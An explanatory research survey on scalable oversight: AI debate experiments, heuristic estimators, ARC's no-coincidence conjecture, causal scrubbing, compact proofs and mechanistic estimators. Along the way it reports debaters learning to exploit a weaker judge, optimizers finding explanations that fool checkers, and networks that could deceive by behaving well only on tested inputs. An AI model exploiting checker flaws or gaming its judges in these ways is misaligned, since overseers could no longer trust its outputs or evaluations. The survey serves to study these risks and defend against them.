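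In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They recruited 507 human judges over five experiments and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

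This is encouraging but modest, because guessing between two statements would give 50% and the judges who saw a debate had started ten points lower than those who heard an adviser. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered. Accuracy on those rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the reported p-value is 1.0, so this gives the claim no real support.

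Their results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). When similar AI judges discussed a case, a judge who held the right answer against a mistaken majority gave it up more often than a lone mistaken judge switched to the right answer.

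*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. One model proposes a solution and defends it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing correct and wrong solutions. The table shows how many points debate added compared with the judge hearing only the proposer.

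| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs of models and rightly present this condition as a hypothesis. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique produced nearly all of the gain. The complexity results depend on long exchanges, and this experiment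 gives no evidence that today's models benefit from them. However, the models had not been trained to debate, and rebuttals might matter more during training.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) finds that debate makes models trained on the verdicts of a fixed, weaker AI judge less likely to exploit the judge's mistakes. However, according to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) improved mathematical accuracy by training debaters with a weaker judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

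In all the recent experiments with reported scores, the researchers knew the correct answers. They could check answers to the tasks of Elasky and colleagues by running a program or comparing a grid with the solution, and the claims about COVID-19 and technology had recorded answers. The debaters in those two experiments with people may well have had to weigh evidence, but none of the tasks was designed so that a valid argument would be defeated by a consideration it left out. Number theory could supply such a test. For example, Euler's conjecture about fourth powers had no known answer until 1988, and debaters who don't know the outcome could argue about it from heuristics alone.

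## Whether a checker can be sound against every possible explanation

Debate depends on an opponent who can find what the first arguer left out. A checker that no explanation could mislead would not need an opponent. There are several ways to make this idea precise, and they demand different things:

- *Robust acceptance* is a requirement on a heuristic estimator. Some argument must bring the estimate close to the right value and keep it there, whatever other arguments anyone adds.
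- *Heuristic soundness* is also a requirement on an estimator. If a statement is true, then whatever case someone makes against it, there must be a reply that keeps its probability above zero.
- *Ordinary soundness* is a requirement on a checker that accepts or rejects claims. No explanation, however chosen, may make it accept a claim it should reject.

### Arguments that survive every addition

Christiano and colleagues state robust acceptance for a quantity X, such as the number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶, and a value μ that a good informal argument gives for it. The estimator E has to meet this condition:

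there is an argument π such that E(X, π₁, …, πₙ) ≈ μ for every set {π₁, …, πₙ} that contains π

Here π is a formal version of the informal argument. Nobody knows the true number of twin primes, so in practice μ is a value experts would be astonished to have to revise.

How close the estimate must stay depends on the problem. SHA-256 is a function that scrambles its input into 256 random-looking bits. Under the presumption of independence, a random input has a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ of producing all zeros. Arguments that change this figure by about 2⁻²⁵⁶ are easy to find and harmless. An argument that raised it to 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major advance in code-breaking, so we should suspect any estimator that accepted one.

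A programmer could meet the condition for any finite list of examples by writing the answers into the program. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to test estimators on examples that the estimators' designers have not seen.

An estimator that looks sensible can still allow arguments for arbitrary conclusions. Christiano and colleagues give an example based on Cramér's model, which number theorists often use. The model treats the primes as a random set that includes each number x with probability 1/ln x. To account for facts the model ignores, such as parity, the estimator would let people prove facts about the primes and then consider only random sets that share those facts.

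For example, the claim that 10¹⁰⁰ is prime has a probability of about 1/230 in the model. An arguer proves the statement "either 10¹⁰⁰ is prime, or the primes below 100 are exactly 2, 3, 5, …, 97", which is true because its second half is true. But a random set has less than one chance in a trillion of matching that list, so nearly all the random sets that satisfy the statement include 10¹⁰⁰. The estimated probability that 10¹⁰⁰ is prime therefore rises to almost 1. A critic can bring it back to 1/230 by proving that the list is correct, but the arguer can then repeat the trick with the primes between 100 and 200. A proof that 10¹⁰⁰ is even would end this dispute, but the trick also works for claims that nobody can settle.

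Robust acceptance can't hold for every quantity, because selected terms can push some sums back and forth forever.

### Truths that nobody can argue down to zero

Heuristic soundness reverses the order of play. A critic first presents any set of arguments against a statement φ, and a supporter then adds replies. The value of φ is the lowest probability that the critic can force when the supporter replies as well as possible:

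inf sup E(φ) = inf over π₁, …, πₙ of sup over πₙ₊₁, …, πₘ of E(φ, π₁, …, πₘ)

An estimator is heuristically sound if inf sup E(φ) is greater than 0 for every true statement φ, where "inf" and "sup" mean the lowest and highest values that the estimate can reach or approach. This condition does not limit what people can make the estimator return for false statements.

A heuristically sound estimator must give a true claim a probability above zero, but claims about every whole number usually start at zero. If each case independently has a 99.9% chance of holding, the first 10,000 all hold with a probability of about 0.005%, and all of them hold with probability zero. If such a claim is true, the estimator therefore needs an argument that makes the later cases far more likely than they first appeared.

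Christiano and colleagues summarize heuristic soundness as "everything happens for a reason". Suppose someone discovered that, beyond some huge number, p + 2 is composite for every prime p they test. The usual heuristic gives probability zero to there being only finitely many twin primes. If there really were only finitely many, heuristic soundness would require some argument that made this plausible, such as a relation between p and p + 2 that everyone had overlooked.

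Several kinds of estimator meet the condition without capturing this idea. One follows the longest argument. Another assigns a statement probability zero only after receiving a disproof. A third treats a long run of successful cases as evidence for the rest, and a fourth always allows for an undiscovered reason. The condition is interesting only for an estimator that reasons deductively from the structure of the problem and can return zero.

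Christiano and colleagues also consider how far above zero the probability should stay. The first k bits of a perfectly random number have 2ᵏ possible values, and no estimator can be expected to assign the right one a probability much above 2⁻ᵏ. They therefore propose that inf sup E(φ) should exceed ε × 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of φ in bits and ε is a small constant. If the estimator's probabilities are well calibrated, we should expect at most about ε true statements to fall below that limit.

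The history of mathematics offers some support. In 1853, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Mathematicians later found a heuristic explanation, though the only known proof assumes strong forms of the unproved Riemann hypothesis. Christiano and colleagues believe that most well-studied regularities of this kind now have explanations. Their judgement is informal, since nobody has defined "explanation" precisely enough to count them.

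Christiano and colleagues' best candidate for an exception is the consistency of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. There are infinitely many possible proofs, and if each has some chance of ending in a contradiction, the axioms would almost certainly be inconsistent. But the axioms describe how to build ever larger sets from simpler ones, which might explain why they are consistent. Christiano and colleagues can't tell whether an ideal estimator would accept this explanation.

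### Why lasting confidence in every truth is impossible

A stronger requirement would be that for every true statement φ, some argument can bring the estimate as close to 1 as we like and keep it there, so that sup inf E(φ) = 1. A sentence that refers to itself rules this out. Let G be the sentence "sup inf E(G) is less than 1", which means that no argument can bring the estimate for G as close to 1 as we like and keep it there.

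Whether G is true or false, there is a truth of which the estimator cannot become lastingly confident. If G is true, that truth is G itself. If G is false, it is "not G", because people can make the estimator lastingly confident of G, and so lastingly confident that "not G" is false.

Christiano and colleagues use a similar sentence with inf sup in place of sup inf, and conclude that inf sup E(φ) cannot equal 1 for every true φ either. This doesn't follow if the estimate can oscillate, because both G and "not G" can then have an inf sup of 1. The estimator that defers to the longest argument is a counterexample, since a supporter of any statement can always write more. Their argument does rule out lasting confidence in every true φ, which is the more useful property.

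They know of no similar obstacle to heuristic soundness. The natural candidate for one is the sentence "inf sup E(G) = 0". If it were true, the estimator would be unsound. But it can be false without creating an obstacle, as long as its supporters can always revive it, because heuristic soundness allows people to revive false statements.

In *Explanation-Gödel and Plausibility-Gödel*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applies Gödel's incompleteness theorem to a program that accepts or rejects explanations. Suppose the program accepts explanations only for true statements, and consider the sentence "the program accepts no explanation of this sentence". If the sentence were false, the program would accept an explanation of a false statement, which contradicts the assumption. So the sentence is true, and the program accepts no explanation of it. Calling the explanations heuristic makes no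 difference, because any sound system that a computer can check is a proof system for the purposes of Gödel's theorem.

Aaronson then reports Paul Christiano's idea of asking only for plausibility arguments that further thought might overturn. The corresponding sentence is "the program accepts no argument for the plausibility of this sentence". It can be false without contradiction, because there can be a plausible argument for a false statement. Aaronson still finds it odd that the existence of an accepted argument would immediately refute its own conclusion.

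An estimator can recover from a misleading argument by changing its answer. Christiano and colleagues consider the sentence "no argument raises the probability of this sentence to 1". They expect that some argument does. Running the estimator on that argument would prove the sentence false, and its probability would then fall permanently to zero. A program that receives one argument and gives a final verdict cannot revise that verdict after the refutation.

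These problems arise because statements in arithmetic can cover infinitely many numbers. For a finite object such as a circuit, a checker can be sound and also accept every truth, because an explanation can list every case. But a circuit with 300 input bits has 2³⁰⁰ cases, and a list that long explains nothing, so the difficult question for finite objects is whether short explanations are enough.

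### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, for example, we would expect someone to be able to explain why, even without a proof. Eric Neyman turned a version of this principle into a precise conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

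The conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. P(C) is the property that whenever the last n bits of an input are all zeros, the last n bits of the output are not all zeros. We can call an input that breaks this rule a bad input. The conjecture says that there is a polynomial-time program V, which reads a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

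1. For every C with the property P(C), some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C makes V(C, π) = 1.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

To see why the property would be an outrageous coincidence, treat a random circuit as a random rearrangement of all the 3n-bit strings. Cryptographers conjecture that random reversible circuits of modest depth are hard to tell apart from this. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is about

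(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, there are about a million such inputs and we expect 1,024 of them to be bad. The probability that none is bad is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

As n grows, this probability eventually becomes so small that, if circuits could have the property only by luck, we would expect none of them to have it. Neyman suggests drawing a random circuit with n² layers of n gates each, where every gate is one of the 40,320 reversible functions of three bits and the wires connect to the gates at random. For n = 20, there are at most about 2²³¹'⁰⁰⁰ such circuits, and the probability that a given one has the property by luck is about 2⁻¹'⁵¹³'⁰⁰⁰.

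Yet some circuits do have the property. A circuit that applies a NOT gate to every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones, so it is obvious from its structure that it has no bad inputs. Under the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some feature that V can recognize when given short advice, and nearly all random circuits lack such a feature.

### How a single piece of advice settles the verdict

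Unlike an estimator, V reads one piece of advice at a time and has no input for counter-arguments. Once some advice has made V accept a circuit, no later argument can change that result. Acceptance is therefore monotonic, as it is for proofs.

The drawback is that accepting an explanation establishes less than accepting a proof. It shows only that the circuit has some feature that could give it the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. A bad input must end in n zeros, and the first n bits don't affect the scrambling, so whether an input is bad depends only on the middle n bits. Each of the 2ⁿ cases is bad with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so we expect one bad case, and the probability that there are none is about 1/e, or 37%.

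V has to accept all the circuits of this kind that have the property. If it can't distinguish them from the rest, it must also accept the 63% that don't. The Alignment Research Center regards errors like this as inevitable. A bad input would be a conclusive objection to P(C), and a computer could check it by running the circuit once. It would not be an objection to V's verdict, because the circuit would still have the feature that the advice described.

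An accepted random circuit may therefore be very unlikely to have the property. For example, if V accepts 1% of random circuits and one in a million has the property, at most one in 10,000 accepted circuits has it. A rejection is also weak evidence that a circuit lacks the property, since different advice might have worked.

### What an adversary could still do

The conjecture gives full ordinary soundness for the 99% of random circuits that V gets right. No advice makes V accept such a circuit, even if whoever chose it had unlimited computing power and knew exactly how V works. This is much stronger protection than a heuristic estimator or a debate with limited debaters provides.

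But the 99% refers to circuits drawn at random, so it doesn't protect against an adversary who chooses the circuit. He can start with a circuit that passes its first n bits through unchanged. He picks any setting of the middle bits, sets the last n bits to zero, runs the circuit, and puts a NOT gate after each of the last n outputs that is 1. The last n outputs are now all zero on that input, so he knows a bad input. If he merges the NOT gates into the final layer, the circuit looks like any other of its kind, and V will presumably accept it when given the explanation that the first n bits pass through.

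The other half of the conjecture does apply to circuits built by adversaries. If such a circuit has the property, some short advice makes V accept it, however well the builder has hidden the structure. But the conjecture is only that this advice exists, not that anyone can find it, which is a serious limitation if the builder won't cooperate or the object is an obfuscated neural network.

### The relation to NP and coNP

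Deciding whether P(C) holds is a coNP problem, since a single bad input disproves it. Neyman also shows that the problem is as hard as any in coNP.

He starts with an ordinary circuit D that turns n bits into one bit, and builds a reversible circuit on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. The new circuit leaves x and y unchanged, and flips every bit of z exactly when D(x) = 0. If z starts as all zeros, it therefore ends as all zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has the property P exactly when D never outputs 1. (The post says "satisfiable" here where it should say "unsatisfiable".) Deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1 is NP-complete, so deciding whether it never does is coNP-complete. Other simple questions about reversible circuits are just as hard. For example, *StoqMA meets distribution testing* (2020) proves that it is coNP-complete to decide whether two of them always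 give the same output.

If V made no mistakes, the advice would be a short proof of P(C). The problem would then be in NP as well, and NP would equal coNP. Nearly all complexity theorists think that the two classes differ, and so does the Alignment Research Center. The conjecture is weaker because V may accept circuits that lack the property, as long as they are rare among random circuits. For example, V could accept every circuit that Neyman's construction produces, because a random circuit would very rarely leave two thirds of its bits unchanged. The usual examples of hard problems are therefore not counterexamples to the conjecture. To refute it, someone would need circuits that have the property but that no efficient program can distinguish from typical random circuits, even with the best short advice.

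The conjecture would follow if NP equaled coNP. Disproving it would therefore also prove that NP and coNP differ, and hence that P and NP differ, which is a famous open problem. Neyman thinks that if the conjecture is true, it is probably independent of ZFC, meaning that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove it, because it seems impossible to prove that no circuit has the property by chance. He still considers it realistic to find a particular program V that probably works.

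### Versions that were too easy

The Alignment Research Center reached this form of the conjecture after simpler ones turned out to be uninteresting. The first version used ordinary circuits and the property of outputting 1 on every input. Under some natural ways of drawing deep random circuits, most circuits give the same output for every input, so the property is not surprising. Where it is surprising, V doesn't need the advice because it can test a few inputs.

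The next version concerned whether a circuit that turns 2n bits into n bits ever outputs all zeros. Testing no longer works, because an input that gives all zeros may be too rare to find, but the problem with random circuits remained. Reversible circuits seem to avoid both problems. The choice of gates still matters, as a comment on *A computational no-coincidence principle* shows. Toffoli gates, which are common reversible gates, always turn an all-zero input into an all-zero output. No circuit made only of these gates has the property, so for them a program that always rejects would make the conjecture true. Neyman's random circuits avoid this problem by using all the reversible functions of three bits.

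The Alignment Research Center also proved a version about triangles in graphs. Each graph has three groups of n points, and each possible link between points in different groups is present with a probability of about 1/√n. A random graph then has about n^1.5 triangles, with a standard deviation of about n^0.75. A graph counts as a "coincidence" if it has more than about n^1.75 triangles, which is so far above average that we would not expect it by chance in any of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs. A program that runs in time proportional to the number of links accepts every large graph with this many triangles when given suitable advice. The chance that some advice would make it accept a random graph shrinks to zero as n grows.

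Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to permanents. The principle was not difficult to prove even for permanents, which are very hard to compute exactly. The researchers concluded that neither setting was rich enough, so these proofs are little evidence for the conjecture about circuits. In *refuting NCP*, the blogger awestover questions whether the triangle version needs advice. He sketches a program that accepts any graph in which some point has unusually many links, and otherwise counts the triangles directly. This would take roughly n² steps, compared with about n^1.5 for the version with advice.

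Another commenter proposes replacing circuits with transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, and replacing P with the property of predicting some source of text well on average. The objection to the first version seems to apply here too. V could usually estimate a network's average performance well by testing it on a moderate sample of text, so V would hardly need an explanation.

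### Arguments about whether it is true

On the forum LessWrong, where most of the public discussion of the conjecture has taken place, one commenter asks why we should expect a short explanation for a circuit drawn at random from all those that have the property. Neyman replies that his group tried this with small circuits, and it was obvious in each case why the circuit had the property. This is some evidence, but structure is easier to find in a small circuit. For large circuits, he relies on the original intuition that a circuit is far too unlikely to have the property by luck alone.

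A second commenter thinks the general principle is almost certainly false. Gödel showed that some fairly short theorems have only astronomically long proofs, and some numerical patterns hold for a very long time before they break. The commenter argues that it would be strange if the two never occurred together. ARC replies that a reason need not be a proof, and that V does not have to treat its advice as one. The commenter answers that any system of heuristic reasons will have its own version of Gödel's sentence. That is a good objection to the hope that a heuristic system can explain every mathematical truth, but a weaker one to the conjecture, because V only needs to detect that a circuit is unusual. For example, a circuit designed to search for contradictions in ZFC would probably look very different from a random one.

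The same commenter points out that many facts about simple programs seem to have no explanation beyond what happens when the programs are run. Jacob Hilton of ARC replies that ten bits can specify about 1,000 possible events, so if each has a 1% chance of happening, around ten will happen without needing an explanation. An event needs an explanation only if it is far too unlikely to be expected by chance among that many possibilities. The conjecture therefore uses a property with a probability of e^(−2ⁿ), which is so small that, for large n, not even one circuit would be expected to have it by chance.

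This reply also covers an example awestover considers, random logical formulas with many clauses. With enough clauses, these formulas are nearly always impossible to satisfy, yet standard methods usually need exponentially long proofs to show it. We should expect a random formula of this kind to be impossible to satisfy, so there is no coincidence to explain. Awestover did not refute the principle, but he guesses that it holds for many easily compressed systems for uninteresting reasons and fails in general.

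Someone else argues that nobody could ever present a proven counterexample. Such a counterexample would have to be an infinite family of circuits, with a proof that they all have the property. But V could accept that proof as its advice, with small changes for each circuit. Neyman points out that a disproof might instead show that every possible V misses some circuit with the property, without identifying the circuit.

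ARC's researchers admit that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. As yet, neither side has a decisive argument.

### Moving from 99% towards 100%

The 99% figure is somewhat arbitrary, and several readers asked whether a higher one would work. In one reply, ARC suggests that "99%" could become "all but an exponentially small fraction". Another possibility is to allow any error rate ε above zero, with longer advice or a slower V for smaller ε.

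*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), by the LessWrong user glauberdebona, tries to derive the second version from the original. The argument starts with a V that wrongly accepts at most 1% of the random circuits that lack the property. Deciding whether V wrongly accepts a given circuit is an NP problem, because the advice and a bad input together show that it does. A standard translation can therefore turn any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that lacks the property exactly when V wrongly accepts C.

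The new program accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C) with suitable advice. If C has the property, so does f(C), and both pass. If C lacks the property, so does f(C), so even if V wrongly accepts C, it may still reject f(C). If each round catches at least half the remaining mistakes, ten rounds reduce the error rate from 1% to about 0.001%.

The post has to assume that each round catches some fixed share of the mistakes. This is doubtful, because f(C) is not a random circuit. The simplest translation would resemble Neyman's construction, which leaves most of the bits unchanged, and V may accept every such circuit. The post suggests that translating through several other problems first might remove this structure, but that is only a hope. Even if the assumption holds, the bound on the running time grows exponentially with 1/ε.

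If V's running time grew only in proportion to log(1/ε), NP would equal coNP, which is widely believed to be false. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so such a V could bring the error rate below one circuit in the whole set and would then make no mistakes. In the comments on *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, ARC's researchers say that they find the slower version plausible and that it would not much reduce their confidence in the original. The post's author is inclined to think the conjecture is false.

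### Structure as compression

ARC said in 2025 that it had not worked directly on the conjecture for some time, although its research programme partly depends on something like it being true. In a more recent account, an ARC researcher says the group's best guess is that advice should be some form of compressed description.

A simple count shows why compression is relevant. Suppose only one in 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits has a certain property. There are then 2⁹⁰⁰ such strings, and we can specify one by its position in a list of them. That takes 900 bits plus a description of the property. If the property is easy to describe, the total is less than 1,000 bits, so a coincidence of this kind always makes the string compressible. But a program may have to go through up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates to recover the string from its position, so the description is useless as advice to an efficient checker.

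ARC is therefore looking for short descriptions that a program can also unpack in a reasonable time, perhaps a series in which longer descriptions run faster. The researcher says the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag".

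## Checking explanations of neural networks that an optimizer produced

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not expect people to explain large neural networks by hand. In a plan it published along with surprise accounting, a program starts from a general-purpose explanation with many adjustable numbers and changes them little by little to improve the explanation's score. This search keeps whatever raises the score, including explanations that score well only because of a flaw in the checker, so it can produce misleading explanations without any intent to mislead.

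Suppose a checker accepts one in 10,000 false explanations. A researcher who tries ten has about one chance in a thousand of getting one accepted, while a program that tries a million will get about a hundred accepted.

The network itself adds to the difficulty. Developers train it until its outputs look good to them, and a network that behaved well only during training and testing could look just as good. ARC contrasts this with nature, which nobody has optimized to look good to us. Prime numbers are like nature in this respect, because nobody hid their parity, even though it is easy to overlook.

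### Testing an explanation by swapping activations

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes an early attempt to test explanations of networks automatically. A network computes its output through many intermediate numbers, called activations. An explanation assigns a meaning to some of the activations and treats the rest as irrelevant. If the explanation is correct, the network should perform just as well after we replace an activation with its value on a different input, as long as the two inputs agree on whatever the activation is supposed to represent.

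Suppose a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A computes whether the first number is above 3, part B computes whether the second is, and a later part computes whether at least one of them is. The third number and part C are supposed to be irrelevant. When the network runs on (5, 6, 7), we may give A the activation it has on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. We may give C its activation on any input. The algorithm works back from the output, making random swaps wherever the hypothesis allows them, and then measures the network's average performance. A score of 100% means the network does as well as it did without the swaps, and 0% means it does as badly as if someone had shuffled the correct answers.

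Redwood's researchers tried this on two small networks. One checks whether the parentheses in a string are balanced. The researchers' explanations of this network scored between 72% and 88%, with the most detailed one scoring lowest. The other is a language model that has learned to continue repeated phrases. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" has just appeared again, it predicts "B". A simple explanation of how it does this scored only 35%, but the score rose to 86% when the researchers allowed for several more ways that information reaches the relevant parts. The test can therefore detect an explanation that is much too simple.

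### How errors cancel

A high score is less informative, because the test compares averages. Suppose a network is supposed to add three digits and a fourth number that is either 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. To check the false hypothesis that the network ignores the fourth number, the test replaces that number at random. Half the time the replacement is the same as the original, and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time a 1 becomes −1, which cancels the network's mistake, and the error is 0. In the remaining quarter a −1 becomes 1, and the error is 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis scores 100%.

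A false hypothesis can also make a network seem better than it is. For example, a network might play a game in which it is asked for the value of a bit that it has no way to work out. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The network's best policy is to guess in easy rounds and say "I don't know" in hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points per round if the two kinds are equally common.

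Suppose the hypothesis is that the network answers every hard round correctly. A hard round whose answer is 1 is then equivalent to an easy round in which the network guesses 1, so the test may swap them. About half the time, these swaps replace the network's "I don't know" in a hard round with the correct answer. The network's average rises from 0.25 to about 2.6 points per round because the hypothesis contains the correct answers and the swaps pass them to the network.

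Anyone who compared 2.6 with 0.25 would see that something was wrong. But a search rewarded for making the two figures match could produce an explanation with just enough of this leakage to make up for whatever else it leaves out.

Checking each input separately would catch the false hypothesis about addition, since the errors are now 0, 2 or 4 instead of always 2. For this reason, Redwood's researchers later began looking at individual inputs. But this stricter comparison also penalizes an explanation for omitting random noise that makes no difference on average.

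### Letting an adversary add detail

Redwood Research attributes such failures to the defeasibility of explanations in interpretability rather than to a flaw specific to its own test. As a remedy, it suggests letting an adversary make a hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the result most. In the guessing game, the adversary would add that the network treats easy and hard rounds differently. The test could then swap hard rounds only with other hard rounds, and the average would fall back to 0.25.

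Like debate, this method depends on an adversary who can find what the explanation omits. It also fails on the addition example. If the adversary adds that the fourth number matters, the test leaves that number alone and the average error is 2, the same as before. No other added detail changes the average either, because random swaps always turn 1 into −1 as often as −1 into 1. An adversary who could choose the swaps would expose the flaw in the hypothesis by always inserting a 1, which would raise the average error to 3.

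Redwood's researchers also didn't know how to combine two hypotheses that divide the same network into parts in incompatible ways. ARC had worked on essentially the same problem without solving it. Redwood's researchers suspected that no efficient algorithm could reject every false explanation, since doing so is probably NP-hard.

There has been little direct follow-up. In a later comment on the post, Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote it, says its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led Redwood Research to abandon the field a few months later. He thinks others have made little use of the test partly because it makes their explanations look bad, and he thinks those explanations really are unimpressive. He also regrets having thought he knew how to interpret the scores, since an explanation that scores 50% might be a useful partial account or worthless. Another commenter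 points to some later uses on very small networks, including one in which an explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic did well on the test.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a mathematical theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully simplifies a network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies statistical tests to six published circuits, which are small parts of a network that supposedly produce some behaviour. The tests check how well a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary.

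### Proofs that a search cannot corrupt

A valid proof stays valid when an optimizer selects it. If a program searches a million valid proofs of lower bounds on a network's accuracy and keeps the one with the highest bound, that bound is still true. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes such proofs shorter.

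Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. The researchers studied one network closely and found that it gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller whole number, and copies whatever it attends to. They then confirmed that the others work the same way.

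Each proof by Gross and colleagues has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a program never overstates the accuracy of any network of this type. The second, which makes up nearly all of the proof's length, is the record of running that program on a particular network. Gross and colleagues devised 102 such programs, and the table gives the average results for some of them.

| Proof | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
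|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately, using the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one of the refinements | 2 million | 34.9% |

Checking every input requires no understanding of the network, but it means running it on all 16.8 million sequences. The next proof relies on how attention mixes information. If a network of this type is right on certain simpler sequences, made from at most three of the numbers in a full sequence, it must also be right on the full sequence. This proof is about four million times shorter, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower.

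Shorter proofs lose accuracy because they bound parts of the network separately. Suppose we want the lowest possible value of f + g, where f is −y, g is y plus something tiny, and y lies between 0 and 10. Separately, f can be as low as −10 and g as low as about 0, which gives a bound of about −10. But f is lowest when y is 10 and g is lowest when y is 0, so they can't both be at their lowest together, and the true minimum is about 0. Someone who knows that g depends almost entirely on y can move most of g into f before taking the minimum. This refinement raises the bound in the table from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

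Gross and colleagues describe a proof as setting every unexplained part of the network to the values that would hurt its performance most. Causal scrubbing sets such parts to random values instead, which allows errors to cancel. A false explanation can only make the bound from a proof low, not false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a way to judge explanations obtained by any other method, and cites follow-up work from 2024 and 2025.

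But assuming the worst about every part makes the proven bound very loose. If 100 errors each have size 1 and random signs, their total is typically about 10, but a proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they approximated four matrices that the network multiplies together. The actual error in the product was small, but the limit they could prove was orders of magnitude larger, and the resulting bound on accuracy was trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate.

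That is the main reason the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, doubts that the method will work for large networks. The networks in the study had a single attention layer and none of the other layers that large language models use, and checking every case was feasible only for inputs of up to four numbers. ARC also published a heuristic explanation of the same kind of network. It roughly follows the second proof in the table but estimates the errors instead of bounding them, and its results are much closer to the true accuracy. But an estimate can be too high, and a search that kept the highest of a million estimates would probably keep an overestimate.

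### Estimators that do not extrapolate

ARC described its current approach in June 2026, in the researcher's account that also discusses the Liouville function. ARC hopes to detect structure in a network as training adds it, and to turn that structure into advice for an estimator that calculates how often the network would cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the network to make this estimate smaller. This training would push the network towards any mistakes the estimator made, so the estimator has to stay accurate even when the network is optimized against it.

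ARC's main safeguard is a rule against assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. If a network does well on 100 random inputs, the estimator may not infer that it does well on average. The rule also applies inside the network, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, the estimator may not infer that they are correlated in general. It may not apply this kind of inference to a complicated object it has calculated from the network either. ARC calls estimators that follow the rule *mechanistic*, though it acknowledges that the term has no clear definition.

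The rule exists because a deceptive network could behave well on every input that anyone tried. Examining its neurons one at a time would not reveal the deception, which would lie in how they interact. ARC therefore wants to divide the network's behaviour into simple pieces with no apparent connection to each other, so that they can't combine to produce something bad.

A mechanistic estimator is not allowed to extrapolate from samples. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, for any type of network and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. Sampling is a demanding standard because it works for any network, although halving its typical error takes about four times as many samples.

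The best evidence for the principle comes from multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer of neurons feeds the next. ARC has an algorithm that uses the weights of such a network to estimate its average output on Gaussian inputs. The algorithm tracks summary statistics called cumulants from layer to layer and reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling.

That accuracy is an average over random weights, which is a serious limitation because training doesn't choose weights at random. An estimator that is exact for nearly all networks but badly wrong for one in a million would have a tiny average error. But if training rewarded low estimates of danger, it might well arrive at one of the exceptions. ARC answers that a network on which the estimator fails must have some structure that explains the failure, and that somebody could supply this structure as advice.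 This is the idea behind the no-coincidence conjecture, and nobody has shown that it holds for trained networks.

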